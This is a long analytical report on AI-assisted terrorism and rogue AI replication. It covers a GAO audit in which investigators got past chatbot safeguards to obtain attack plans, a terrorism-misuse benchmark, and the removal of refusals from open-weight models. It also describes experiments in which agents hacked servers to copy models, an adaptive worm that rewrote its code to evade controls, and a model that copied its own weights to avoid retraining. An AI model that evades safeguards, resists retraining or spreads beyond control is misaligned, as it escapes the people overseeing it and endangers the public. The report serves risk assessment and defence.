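The Boko Haram interviews seriously weaken the claim of slow adoption. Former members said the group first used AI in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Wells could not have known this, because he relied on public evidence and the units worked in camps that outsiders could not observe. The lack of public evidence was therefore a weaker sign that extremists weren't using AI than it seemed at the time.

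The claim that AI makes attacks more efficient rather than creating new kinds has held up better. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported his own research. He expects AI to be a "force multiplier" and thinks it is less likely to produce new types of attack. The motorcycle jumps also support the sceptics' distinction between what a tool can do and what its users believe it can do.

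But a tool that only saves time can still lead to deaths, because it may let more plotters get as far as an attack. The preference for cheap, simple tools that sceptics attribute to terrorists also suggests that terrorists will use chatbots more, since chatbots are cheap, simple and easy to conceal. Chatbots mainly lack reliability, which developers are working hard to improve for their ordinary customers.

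A more basic problem for the alarmed side is that a count of cases, as with the hacking campaigns, can't show uplift. It shows only that extremists use chatbots and what they use them for. The boy in Pirkkala needed a knife and access to a school. If he would have attacked anyway, his case still counts as an AI-assisted attack, even though AI didn't add to the harm.

Half of ICCT's plots ended in a completed attack, but twelve plots are too few to show that chatbots make plotters successful. Even if they were a random sample, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. They are also unlikely to be a random sample, because police investigate completed attacks thoroughly and often search the attacker's devices, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about an attack and then loses interest may never be noticed.

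The rise in cases since 2025 is equally hard to interpret, because far more people use chatbots than did a few years ago. Suppose there are 100 plots every year and plotters are about as likely as anyone else to use chatbots. If the share of people who use them rises from 20% to 60%, the number of plots involving a chatbot rises from 20 to 60, even though plots are no more common or dangerous than before. The count would rise further if investigators had also learned to look for chatbot conversations.

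In 2025, Wells predicted that AI would appear more often in terrorism investigations even without any major change in what terrorists did, because so many people, especially young people, were using chatbots in place of search engines. The later cases fit his prediction, but they would also fit a real increase in danger. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare plots that involved chatbots with similar plots that didn't, and check whether those involving chatbots took less time to prepare or did more damage.

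*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found the terrorist threat persistent rather than fundamentally transformed. This is some evidence against a dramatic effect from AI. However, most of the reports came out in 2025, too early to cover many of the plots ICCT documented, and a national threat level is too crude a measure to reflect a small improvement in attackers' planning.

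The evidence suggests that lone attackers in Europe and North America have mainly used chatbots in place of search engines. The important exception is that chatbots have also encouraged some attackers. Chatbots may be more useful to an armed group such as Boko Haram, which already has fighters, explosives and regular opportunities to test advice and learn from failures. A lone plotter usually gets one attempt, which a wrong answer from a chatbot may ruin.

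AI developers could reduce the uncertainty, because their records may show what plotters asked, where the chatbot refused and whether the plotters kept trying. The records would not show what a plotter could have found elsewhere, but researchers can test that by asking chatbots the same kind of question and comparing the answers with search results. In one such test, Tech Against Terrorism judged around a third of the responses from 27 leading models to be of real use to an attacker.

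## The US audit that obtained attack plans from four chatbots

Records of real plots rarely show how a chatbot responds when someone keeps pressing it for help with an attack. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, tested this on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. All four chatbots produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released on 18 November 2026.

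GAO, which normally audits government departments, ran this test at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. It used survey and web traffic data to pick four of the most popular US chatbots. The investigators tested the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

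GAO used two scenarios. In one, the attacker wanted to kill or injure many people with a bomb, and in the other, to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). This prevented the investigators from choosing an easier task for a particular chatbot, but each chatbot faced only one scenario, once. The requests set off safeguards on all four chatbots, which the investigators bypassed using what GAO calls common techniques. GAO withheld its prompts and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

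### How GAO checked the plans

The investigators checked the chatbots' information by doing research, visiting the sites and interviewing experts. GAO's Kevin Walsh said in an interview that the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable.

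The plans also contained errors. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Site visits revealed misplaced roads in one case and high walls that would have blocked the view in another, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). An attacker who visited the site would probably have noticed most of these errors. An error in the technical instructions would be harder to spot, and GAO could not completely rule one out because it modified some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. Its finding that the devices would work therefore relies partly on expert judgement.

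GAO's short summary for the public refers to "verified, feasible attacks", which is a stronger claim than its test supports. GAO also stressed that it had assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

It is also unclear how much of each plan came from a chatbot. The investigators combined the chatbots' responses with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and answered that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. Both statements can be true, but the objection affects how to interpret the 12 hours. Professional investigators presumably know which question to ask next and which answer to ignore, while a beginner might have taken much longer or trusted a wrong answer.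 GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

### The developers' replies

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also pointed out that GAO had not compared the results with what people could do without AI, and so had not measured how much AI helped. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

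GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support a ranking of the chatbots. Four successes in four attempts are consistent with a wide range of success rates. If an attempt like GAO's worked only half the time, four in a row would still succeed about 6% of the time.

According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and said Astra refused the prompts that had led to them. If those three were among the 325, less than 1% of the responses broke OpenAI's rules. That is a good record for a product with mostly honest users, but an attacker could still use the three answers and ignore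 the rest.

The replay is also an easier test than the original because its prompts were written for an older model, and a real user would react to the new refusals by trying something else. OpenAI ran the replay without independent verification.

Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since. That is plausible, but GAO's results cannot confirm it. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, added that GAO had used paid US accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. The account may therefore have had more freedom, but this isn't much reassurance, since attackers can also pay for subscriptions, as Boko Haram's AI units did.

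The companies' monitoring seems to have been slow. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A late suspension can still stop someone who needs months of help, but not someone who needs only 12 hours.

Walsh concluded that the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies that operate them. He meant that the companies cannot prevent misuse. This differs from loss of control over an AI agent, because each chatbot in the audit did only what its user asked.

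### A third of the answers or three in five of the models

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark covers many more models than GAO's audit did. Press accounts of the benchmark give different figures because they draw on different runs and count different things. Some report that a third of answers were helpful, and others that three in five models failed.

The first figure counts responses in the July 2026 run, which Tech Against Terrorism announced in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, describes this run as a pilot. The second figure counts models in a larger October run, described in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

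| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 27 | 134 |
| Requests | Almost 2,500 in total | A set of 627 |
| Unit in the headline figure | Responses | Models |
| Headline result | About a third gave usable help | About three in five failed |

The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) breaks down the October result further. Of the 134 models, 81 gave a complete answer, 51 gave useful advice and two provisionally passed. The 81 models are 60% of the total, which matches the three in five that failed.

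A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing consistently. If every request in the set concerned mass casualties, a model that gave a complete answer to one request in 1,000 would still fail about 47% of the time, although it would be hundreds of times safer than the average July response suggests. Such a strict rule makes sense if an attacker needs only one good answer. But it groups a model with a single lapse with one that answers everything, so the score out of 100 is better for comparing models.

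Two open-weight models that someone had modified to remove their refusals may have raised the July average. They complied with 89% and 100% of dangerous requests. If they were among the 27 models and every model got the same number of questions, the other 25 gave usable help about 28% of the time. Results also varied widely between models. McElroy reports that some fully refused almost 90% of requests, while one leading product refused fewer than half.

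In one set of results, 57% of responses were refusals, but another 15% opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied everything the user had asked for. Checking only the opening words would have given a refusal rate of up to 72%.

In the October run, users who announced a terrorist aim got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who claimed a legitimate purpose. Developers can't refuse both groups, because some users who claim a legitimate purpose are telling the truth. Checking users' identities might help more than further training, though honest users would lose some privacy.

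### Who else tests for terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism calls its benchmark the first built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse, but *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) presented a graded benchmark for extremist content a year earlier. The claim is more convincing if "misuse" means help with preparing an attack.

*Guardrails Under Test* describes what models will tell terrorists as "almost entirely unmeasured". That claim is too strong if it includes developers' private tests. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of forbidden content, and Anthropic used it as a test scenario for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to GNET. But neither company defines extremism in those documents, and Google's equivalent for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Outsiders therefore can't compare the companies' results.

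Government testing may also fail to cover plans for bombings or shootings. The US testing institute CAISI has agreements with the major developers to examine models before release, but these cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Public benchmarks can also test models that no company controls. The October run included 13 open-weight models whose refusals had been removed, a process called "abliteration", and all 13 failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before the process and about 3 afterwards. Unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, so their safeguards were not noticeably worse on release. According to CBS News, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories in late September that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

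Removing a model's refusals doesn't improve its advice, however. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and even its complete answers may be poor. *Guardrails Under Test* similarly distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its guardrails, which determine how much of that help reaches the user. The capability limit is less reassuring for the stronger open-weight models expected in 2027 than for today's weakest ones.

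### What a comparison group would add

Neither GAO nor Tech Against Terrorism compared people using AI with people working without it. GAO accepts that the details in the plans were "not novel" and that many are available online. It is mainly concerned about speed, and says that work that could have taken weeks or months took hours. Without a comparison, "weeks or months" is an estimate, though it could easily be right because chatbots are good at collecting and organising public information. GAO also suggests that chatbots could raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. That would be more serious help than saving time, but establishing it would require the same comparison.

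Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark comes a little closer because, according to McElroy, it assesses help beyond what an ordinary search would find. But the organisation says the benchmark does not measure whether a person could act on the answer.

A controlled trial of planning would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could recruit people with no relevant training, assign them at random to a chatbot or a search engine, and give both groups the same scenario and the same number of hours. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing who had used AI. Nobody would have to build anything. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80% in the share of workable plans, the researchers would need about 40 people in each group. (They would also have to keep the plans secret, which is probably a bigger difficulty than the numbers.)

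The best available comparison is a randomised laboratory trial of practical biology work, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Some of the 153 novices could use AI models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, which would be four people out of 77 and five out of 76 if the groups were almost equal in size. One more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap, so the overall result is very weak evidence about which group did better.

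The researchers also estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task within the procedure by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success, made no difference or more than doubled it. If 20 out of 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval from about 15 to about 52.

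The interval includes 1, the value for no effect, so the trial doesn't establish that AI helped or that it was useless. It does make a huge gain, such as a tenfold increase per task, hard to believe for the models and novices tested.

The uncertainty grows when a person has to complete several tasks in a row. If the same multiplier applied to three tasks, a 1.4-fold gain on each would make success on all three about 2.7 times as likely. At the two ends of the interval, success would be 0.4 times and 18 times as likely. A modest gain on individual tasks could therefore become important over a long procedure, but the trial can't show whether it does.

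Other evidence points to a larger effect, notably the trial without safeguards that Bengio and colleagues cite. Hong and colleagues' participants also used models that are now several generations old. The study is still a useful check on benchmarks because it measured what people managed to do, not just what a model told them.

### From a plan to an attack

An attacker with a workable plan must still get materials, prepare them correctly, reach the target and avoid the police. A better plan from a chatbot helps less if the attacker could have made one as good without the chatbot.

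Suppose, to use invented numbers, that anyone with a workable plan has a 2% chance of completing all the remaining steps. A fairly capable person who could make such a plan alone half the time would have a 1% chance of a successful attack. A chatbot that always supplied a workable plan would double this to 2%. Someone with only a 5% chance of making a plan alone would start at 0.1%, so the same chatbot would increase that person's chance twentyfold. Neither person's chance could exceed 2%, because having a plan doesn't make the later steps easier.

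The example suggests that chatbots could make a large difference to people who can't plan, but sceptics are right that practical obstacles limit the result. It doesn't account for the chance that a chatbot may also help with the later steps, for instance by explaining what went wrong, or that having a plan might persuade someone to make an attempt they would otherwise have abandoned.

An attack plan is hard to carry out when it involves laboratory work, which takes practised skill. A stabbing is much easier to carry out, but a chatbot adds little to the attacker's ability to do it. GAO's bombing scenario falls somewhere in between, since a bomb needs materials and careful construction, and someone may notice each purchase or test. The grid scenario involved damage to particular substations, which is far less than the coordinated failure of many sites needed for a national blackout.

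Homeland Security Newswire treats chatbots' refusals as a weak first defence. It says the harm from their failure depends on the defences behind them, most of which it considers unfinished. That seems a better reading of the audit than Hassan's statement that a terrorist can "walk away with a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. The investigators got plans, but they also contributed to them and needed experts to judge whether the plans would work. A terrorist would have such experts only if a group could provide them.

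A chatbot company could help prevent attacks by noticing the planning in a user's conversations before anyone buys materials. Search engine records offer a similar chance, but a long conversation usually reveals more about a person's intentions. This only works if the company reviews suspicious accounts quickly and contacts the police in serious cases, and it can't work for open-weight models that attackers run themselves.

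### The response in Congress

Congress was considering the subject before the audit. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year. Plural Policy's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) records that Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill and that the House passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025. The bill went to the Senate's Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs the next day.

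Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, introduced a Senate version on 11 June 2026. It would make the assessments public and require briefings to congressional committees within 30 days of each one, according to his office's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026). As of September 2026, both bills were still in the same committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB1736* (2025) and *US SB4762* (2026). If they don't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

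The House bill's summary refers to threats from terrorist organisations, so the bill may not cover people who act alone, as most of the plotters in ICCT's study seem to have done. The Senate bill's summary refers more broadly to the use of generative AI for terrorism, although Scott's office says the bill covers designated terrorist organisations. Judging by these summaries, neither bill would require developers to test or change their models.

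Hassan takes over as chair of the committee that has both bills when the new Congress begins in January. She has announced that one of its first hearings will be on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She also plans to look into requiring more rigorous safety testing, according to FedScoop. GAO made no recommendations because it had examined private products, not a government agency.

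Mandatory testing would need a definition of failure. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to withhold any new model that fails a common test. Under its October rule, they would have had to withhold 81 of 134 models, including some that may have given only one bad answer. A limit on the rate of harmful answers would be easier to meet, but an attacker could still get a harmful answer by trying repeatedly. Pre-release tests would also need to measure how easily someone can remove an open-weight model's refusals, as Tech Against Terrorism recommends.

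States are acting separately. Florida's attorney general expanded an investigation into OpenAI after a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The suspected gunman had allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. An account published by the House Homeland Security Committee describes both the investigation and a demonstration that showed lawmakers how people could use AI tools to find information for acts of terror.

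In March 2026 Pfluger asked GAO for a separate review of how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorist activities and how federal agencies are responding. GAO accepted the request but was still waiting for staff to become available, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*.

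## Experiments on whether AI agents can copy themselves across networks

In November 2024 the research non-profit METR published a threat model of "rogue replication", in which AI agents operate on the internet without an owner, obtain their own resources and evade attempts to shut them down. The chatbots in GAO's audit, by contrast, obeyed their users, and their developers could have switched them off at any time.

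A population of self-replicating agents would need weights, hardware, money and a way to survive shutdown. The weights are easy to get if the agents run an open-weight model. The hardware is harder to get because the model needs a machine with a graphics processor (GPU). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for one GPU that can run a small but capable model at $1–2 an hour, or roughly $9,000–18,000 a year. The agents would need an income to pay this, unless they stole the hardware. Defenders would also keep removing copies, so the population would have to avoid detection or make new copies to replace those it lost.

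*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that draws on METR's work, adds an argument from evolution. Copies that are better at hiding or earning money would gradually outnumber the rest, even if nobody designed them to. But identical copies can't evolve, so this argument only works if the agents change their own code, instructions or models.

### What has changed since 2024

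AISI tests AI models on separate parts of the replication process, and according to Air and colleagues, the success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. A model that succeeds at individual parts can't necessarily complete the whole process. RepliBench, a set of replication tests from 2025, divides the process into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up a copy and keeping it running. If an agent succeeded at each of these 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

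On RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries. A model with a 7% chance of success per try would pass such a task about half the time.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that models could not reliably complete some key steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out computing power. Agents also lost track of their progress on longer tasks. In experiments that May and June, agents avoided the identity checks by breaking into machines instead of renting them. Theft also removes most of the need for money. However, an owner has more reason to take back a stolen machine than a cloud company has to cut off a paying customer.

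The length of the tasks that agents can complete remains a limit. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate by METR that autonomous replication would require an agent capable of tasks that take a person weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. If that length doubles every four months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in spring 2027. At the slower pace of seven months, which Bengio and colleagues give for the period since 2019, it will take until summer 2028. (An agent that fails half the time is a poor employee, but a population of agents can afford many failures if enough copies succeed.)

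Developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

### Copying a model onto a hacked server

Air and colleagues of the research organisation Palisade published their experiment in May 2026. Earlier studies had shown that a model could install a copy of itself on a machine it already had access to. In one, by Pan and colleagues, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. In the new experiment, the agent had to break into the machine first.

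The researchers used a single prompt to instruct each agent to break into a particular server, obtain login details and install a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. They counted a copy as successful when the newly installed model answered requests, even if it did not attack anything itself.

The open-weight models, all from the Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table gives results for five of the ten models tested. The percentages that include refusals are calculated from the published counts.

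| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

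Air and colleagues use the figures without refusals as their headline results. This suits an estimate of what a determined attacker could do, since the refusals were inconsistent and an attacker can remove them from an open-weight model. The lower figures, which include refusals, better reflect how the models behave as released.

Opus 4.6 installed working copies far more often than Opus 4, almost entirely because it was better at moving large files and setting up software rather than at hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but installed a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and installed 29 copies. Moving files and setting up software are ordinary work for a system administrator. Developers train models to do this work because customers pay for it, so they can't easily leave the ability out.

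The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread without further human help to servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next server through a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total.

A single chain shows that this can happen, but gives little idea of how often it would. If every step had the 33% chance measured in the main tests, all three steps would succeed about 4% of the time. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The servers had different flaws, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies were less capable than the original.

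All the servers were much less secure than a well-run real server. Each had one planted flaw that was easy to exploit, with no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated attempts. Each also stored login details where the web application could expose them, which Air and colleagues admit is rare in practice. The agent knew the server's address in advance, and the server had a suitable GPU and enough free space for a model of up to 119 gigabytes. Few machines on the internet have such hardware. The researchers did not test whether an agent could find GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

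### A worm that plans its own attacks

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted the UK's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a fixed set of flaws, so installing the right updates stopped them. In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto described a worm that works out a different attack for each machine (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The team withheld many details to avoid helping criminals, and the paper had not yet completed peer review.

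The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The researchers did not name the model or retrain it. They released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. In each of 15 runs, the worm started from one machine and had seven days to spread without human help.

On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and started copies of itself on 20.4 of them (61.8% of the network). The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, a figure that the press repeated. That percentage matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities that the worm correctly identified, rather than by the 33 machines.

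Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and the failures were mostly due to mistakes the model made in the attack code. When one copy of the worm failed, other copies tried again. If the attempts were independent, three tries would succeed at least once about 82% of the time. This makes a worm more dangerous than its success rate per attempt suggests, at least on a network where nobody reacts to the failures.

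A "copy" here was a running copy of the agent software, usually without its own model, which is a weaker standard than in the Palisade experiment. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, and the worm was designed so that copies on the other machines would query a model elsewhere. In the main runs, even those five didn't run the model. The researchers had too few GPUs to test several networks at once, so they supplied the model from a shared pool.

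The researchers separately tested whether the worm could install a working model and launch a new copy of itself on machines with real GPUs. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). This supports the claim that the worm could sustain itself on stolen hardware, but the main runs did not test this ability together with breaking into machines. The researchers had also built tools that handled much of the copying, because the small model kept making errors when it tried to do this alone.

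The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm read the published information about the flaws and took control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). When WannaCry struck, many organisations had not installed an update that had been available for months. A worm that could use a flaw within days of its publication would leave organisations far less time to install updates.

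The worm also sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls, though nobody had instructed it to improve itself. These changes provide some of the variation that the evolutionary argument requires, but Guan and colleagues do not report that altered copies spread better than the others. For safety, they isolated the network using controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them.

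Every machine on the test network had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or other active defences. The experiment therefore can't show how the worm would find a few weak machines among many strong ones, or how long it would last once a security team noticed it. However, the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, which a criminal would have no reason to do.

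Security practitioners interviewed for TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* mostly urged calm. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet pointed out that real networks have inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools, all of which would hinder a worm. He expected attackers to use AI for separate parts of an attack first. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security assumed that some attacker was already working on a similar tool. He gave no example, so this is a guess, but the espionage campaign and ARTEX suggest that attackers adopt such ideas quickly.

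### When a population of copies grows

The number of copies depends on how fast they appear and how fast defenders remove them. Suppose that each copy makes *b* new copies a day on average, and that defenders shut down a share *d* of all copies each day. The population grows only if *b* is larger than *d*, and its doubling time is:

doubling time = ln 2 / (*b* − *d*)

If *b* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.08, the population grows by 2% a day and doubles in about 35 days (ln 2 / 0.02). If *d* is 0.12, it shrinks by 2% a day and halves in about the same time. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate outside a laboratory.

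Small differences in defence have very large effects over time. In a year, 1,000 copies would grow to almost 1.5 million at the first pair of values, but fall to fewer than one on average at the second. Defenders therefore only have to keep removing copies slightly faster than new ones appear, even if they don't find every copy quickly.

A new population can also die out by chance. If copies appear and disappear at random at these rates, a population that starts with *n* copies eventually dies out with probability (*d*/*b*)ⁿ, provided that *b* is larger than *d*. With *b* at 0.10 and *d* at 0.08, a population that starts with a single escaped copy would have an 80% chance of dying out, compared with about 11% for one that starts with ten. Defenders therefore have good reason to act on the first few copies even if the long-term growth rate looks unfavourable to them.

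Both experiments measured only how fast copies appear under favourable conditions. Nobody was trying to remove the copies, so *d* was zero. The Palisade agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each successful copy, but that time excludes the search for a suitable victim, which could take days or fail.

Ordinary hacking provides some evidence about *d*, the rate at which defenders find and remove copies. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intruder. If defenders found copies at a constant rate and removed them at once, *d* would be about 0.07 per day, and the population would grow if each copy made a new one more often than about every 14 days. A worm that can find victims could easily copy itself that often, although copies that keep scanning networks and moving huge files would probably be noticed sooner than an intruder who is quietly spying.

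The formula is least reliable for large populations. It assumes that new victims are always available, so a constant *b* would produce accelerating growth. The Toronto worm instead added machines at a roughly steady rate at first, then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. The formula also assumes a steady rate of removal, but one discovery may let defenders recognise and remove thousands of copies at once, especially if the copies all share the same software. Defenders would lose some of this advantage if the copies differed from each other, and the Palisade agents did vary how they moved and set up the model.

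Defenders can lower *b* by fixing vulnerable machines or raise *d* by finding copies sooner. This choice also matters in RAND's exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue agents.

### Agents that spread on their own initiative

In both 2026 worm experiments, a person chose the model, gave it the aim of spreading and supplied the first machine. The main technical parts for this kind of deliberate attack now exist, at least against poorly defended machines. An agent that spread on its own initiative would have to overcome several more barriers.

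*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the most often cited study of whether AI agents attempt to replicate without being instructed to. The researchers tested 21 models, putting each in charge of a service on a cluster, a group of computers under common management. One task was to keep the service fast when demand rose, and the other was to keep it available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. Neither prompt mentioned replication. The study found that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

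In the study's tests, however, "replication" mostly meant starting extra copies of the service inside a cluster that the agent already had permission to manage. The study defines self-replication as copying weights, code and supporting software onto other machines, but its tests didn't require an agent to steal weights or break into anything. Adding copies is a normal way to handle high demand, and the study measured the risk that agents would add more than they needed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 technical report, uses nearly the same definition and a similar test, so it has the same weakness.

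The results also depended heavily on the task, so a model's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. When demand rose, Qwen2.5-72B made too many copies in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. When the automated process was shutting copies down, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many in nine of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether threatening agents with shutdown made them ignore a ban on using the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini broke the ban in two trials out of ten without the threat and in three with it. The researchers interpret this increase as a sign of self-preservation, but a difference of one trial is far too small to support that. They also write that the Claude models all obeyed the ban, although their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 adding copies in every trial.

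Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which a model had a reason to escape. In a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the comparison condition. So a model can attempt to escape without being told to, but these attempts depended on a very specific situation. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own tests, even though the models' ability to do so rose sharply.

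Even an agent with a strong tendency to spread would need a model's weights to copy itself. The most capable models run on their developers' guarded servers, and an agent that uses such a model normally can't read the weights file. It could install an open-weight model instead, as Claude did in the Palisade experiment, but the copies would then run on that model, which in Claude's case was Qwen. Opus 4.6 made a working copy in 81% of runs, while the large Qwen model it installed did so in 19% at best. The spread would therefore probably slow after the first step, unless the open-weight model had caught up by then.

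Hardware is another barrier, because the largest models may need specialised equipment that few potential victims own. The agent would also have to get past its developer's monitoring, and nobody would fix it when it broke. Agents have left a sandbox before, as in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, so developers can't assume isolation will hold, but sustaining a population of copies outside a sandbox is much harder than leaving one.

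These barriers make deliberate release by people the more likely source of a spreading population in the near future. Many criminals would want to keep a way to stop their worm, but others might lose control of it or not care. Once copies are spreading without anyone's instructions, it makes little difference to defenders whether a person or an agent started the process.

### Military cyber agents

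States could also build such agents and then lose control of them. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that this is a more concrete danger than the superintelligent AI that many safety researchers worry about. They define a military AI cyber agent as one that plans and carries out cyber operations entirely on its own. As of June 2025, they knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed one.

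They argue that states would probably design such an agent to attack critical infrastructure, because states already use the threat of attacks on power, fuel and water to put pressure on each other. A small state might also want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts off its communications. They also argue that competition would push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly.

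The dead hand is the most troubling part of the argument because its purpose requires it to work without human control. Its makers would supply the weights, the hardware and the aim, which would remove most of the barriers an ordinary agent faces. They might also make it hard to switch off, since an enemy who found an off switch could use it. A false alarm could then start an attack that nobody could stop.

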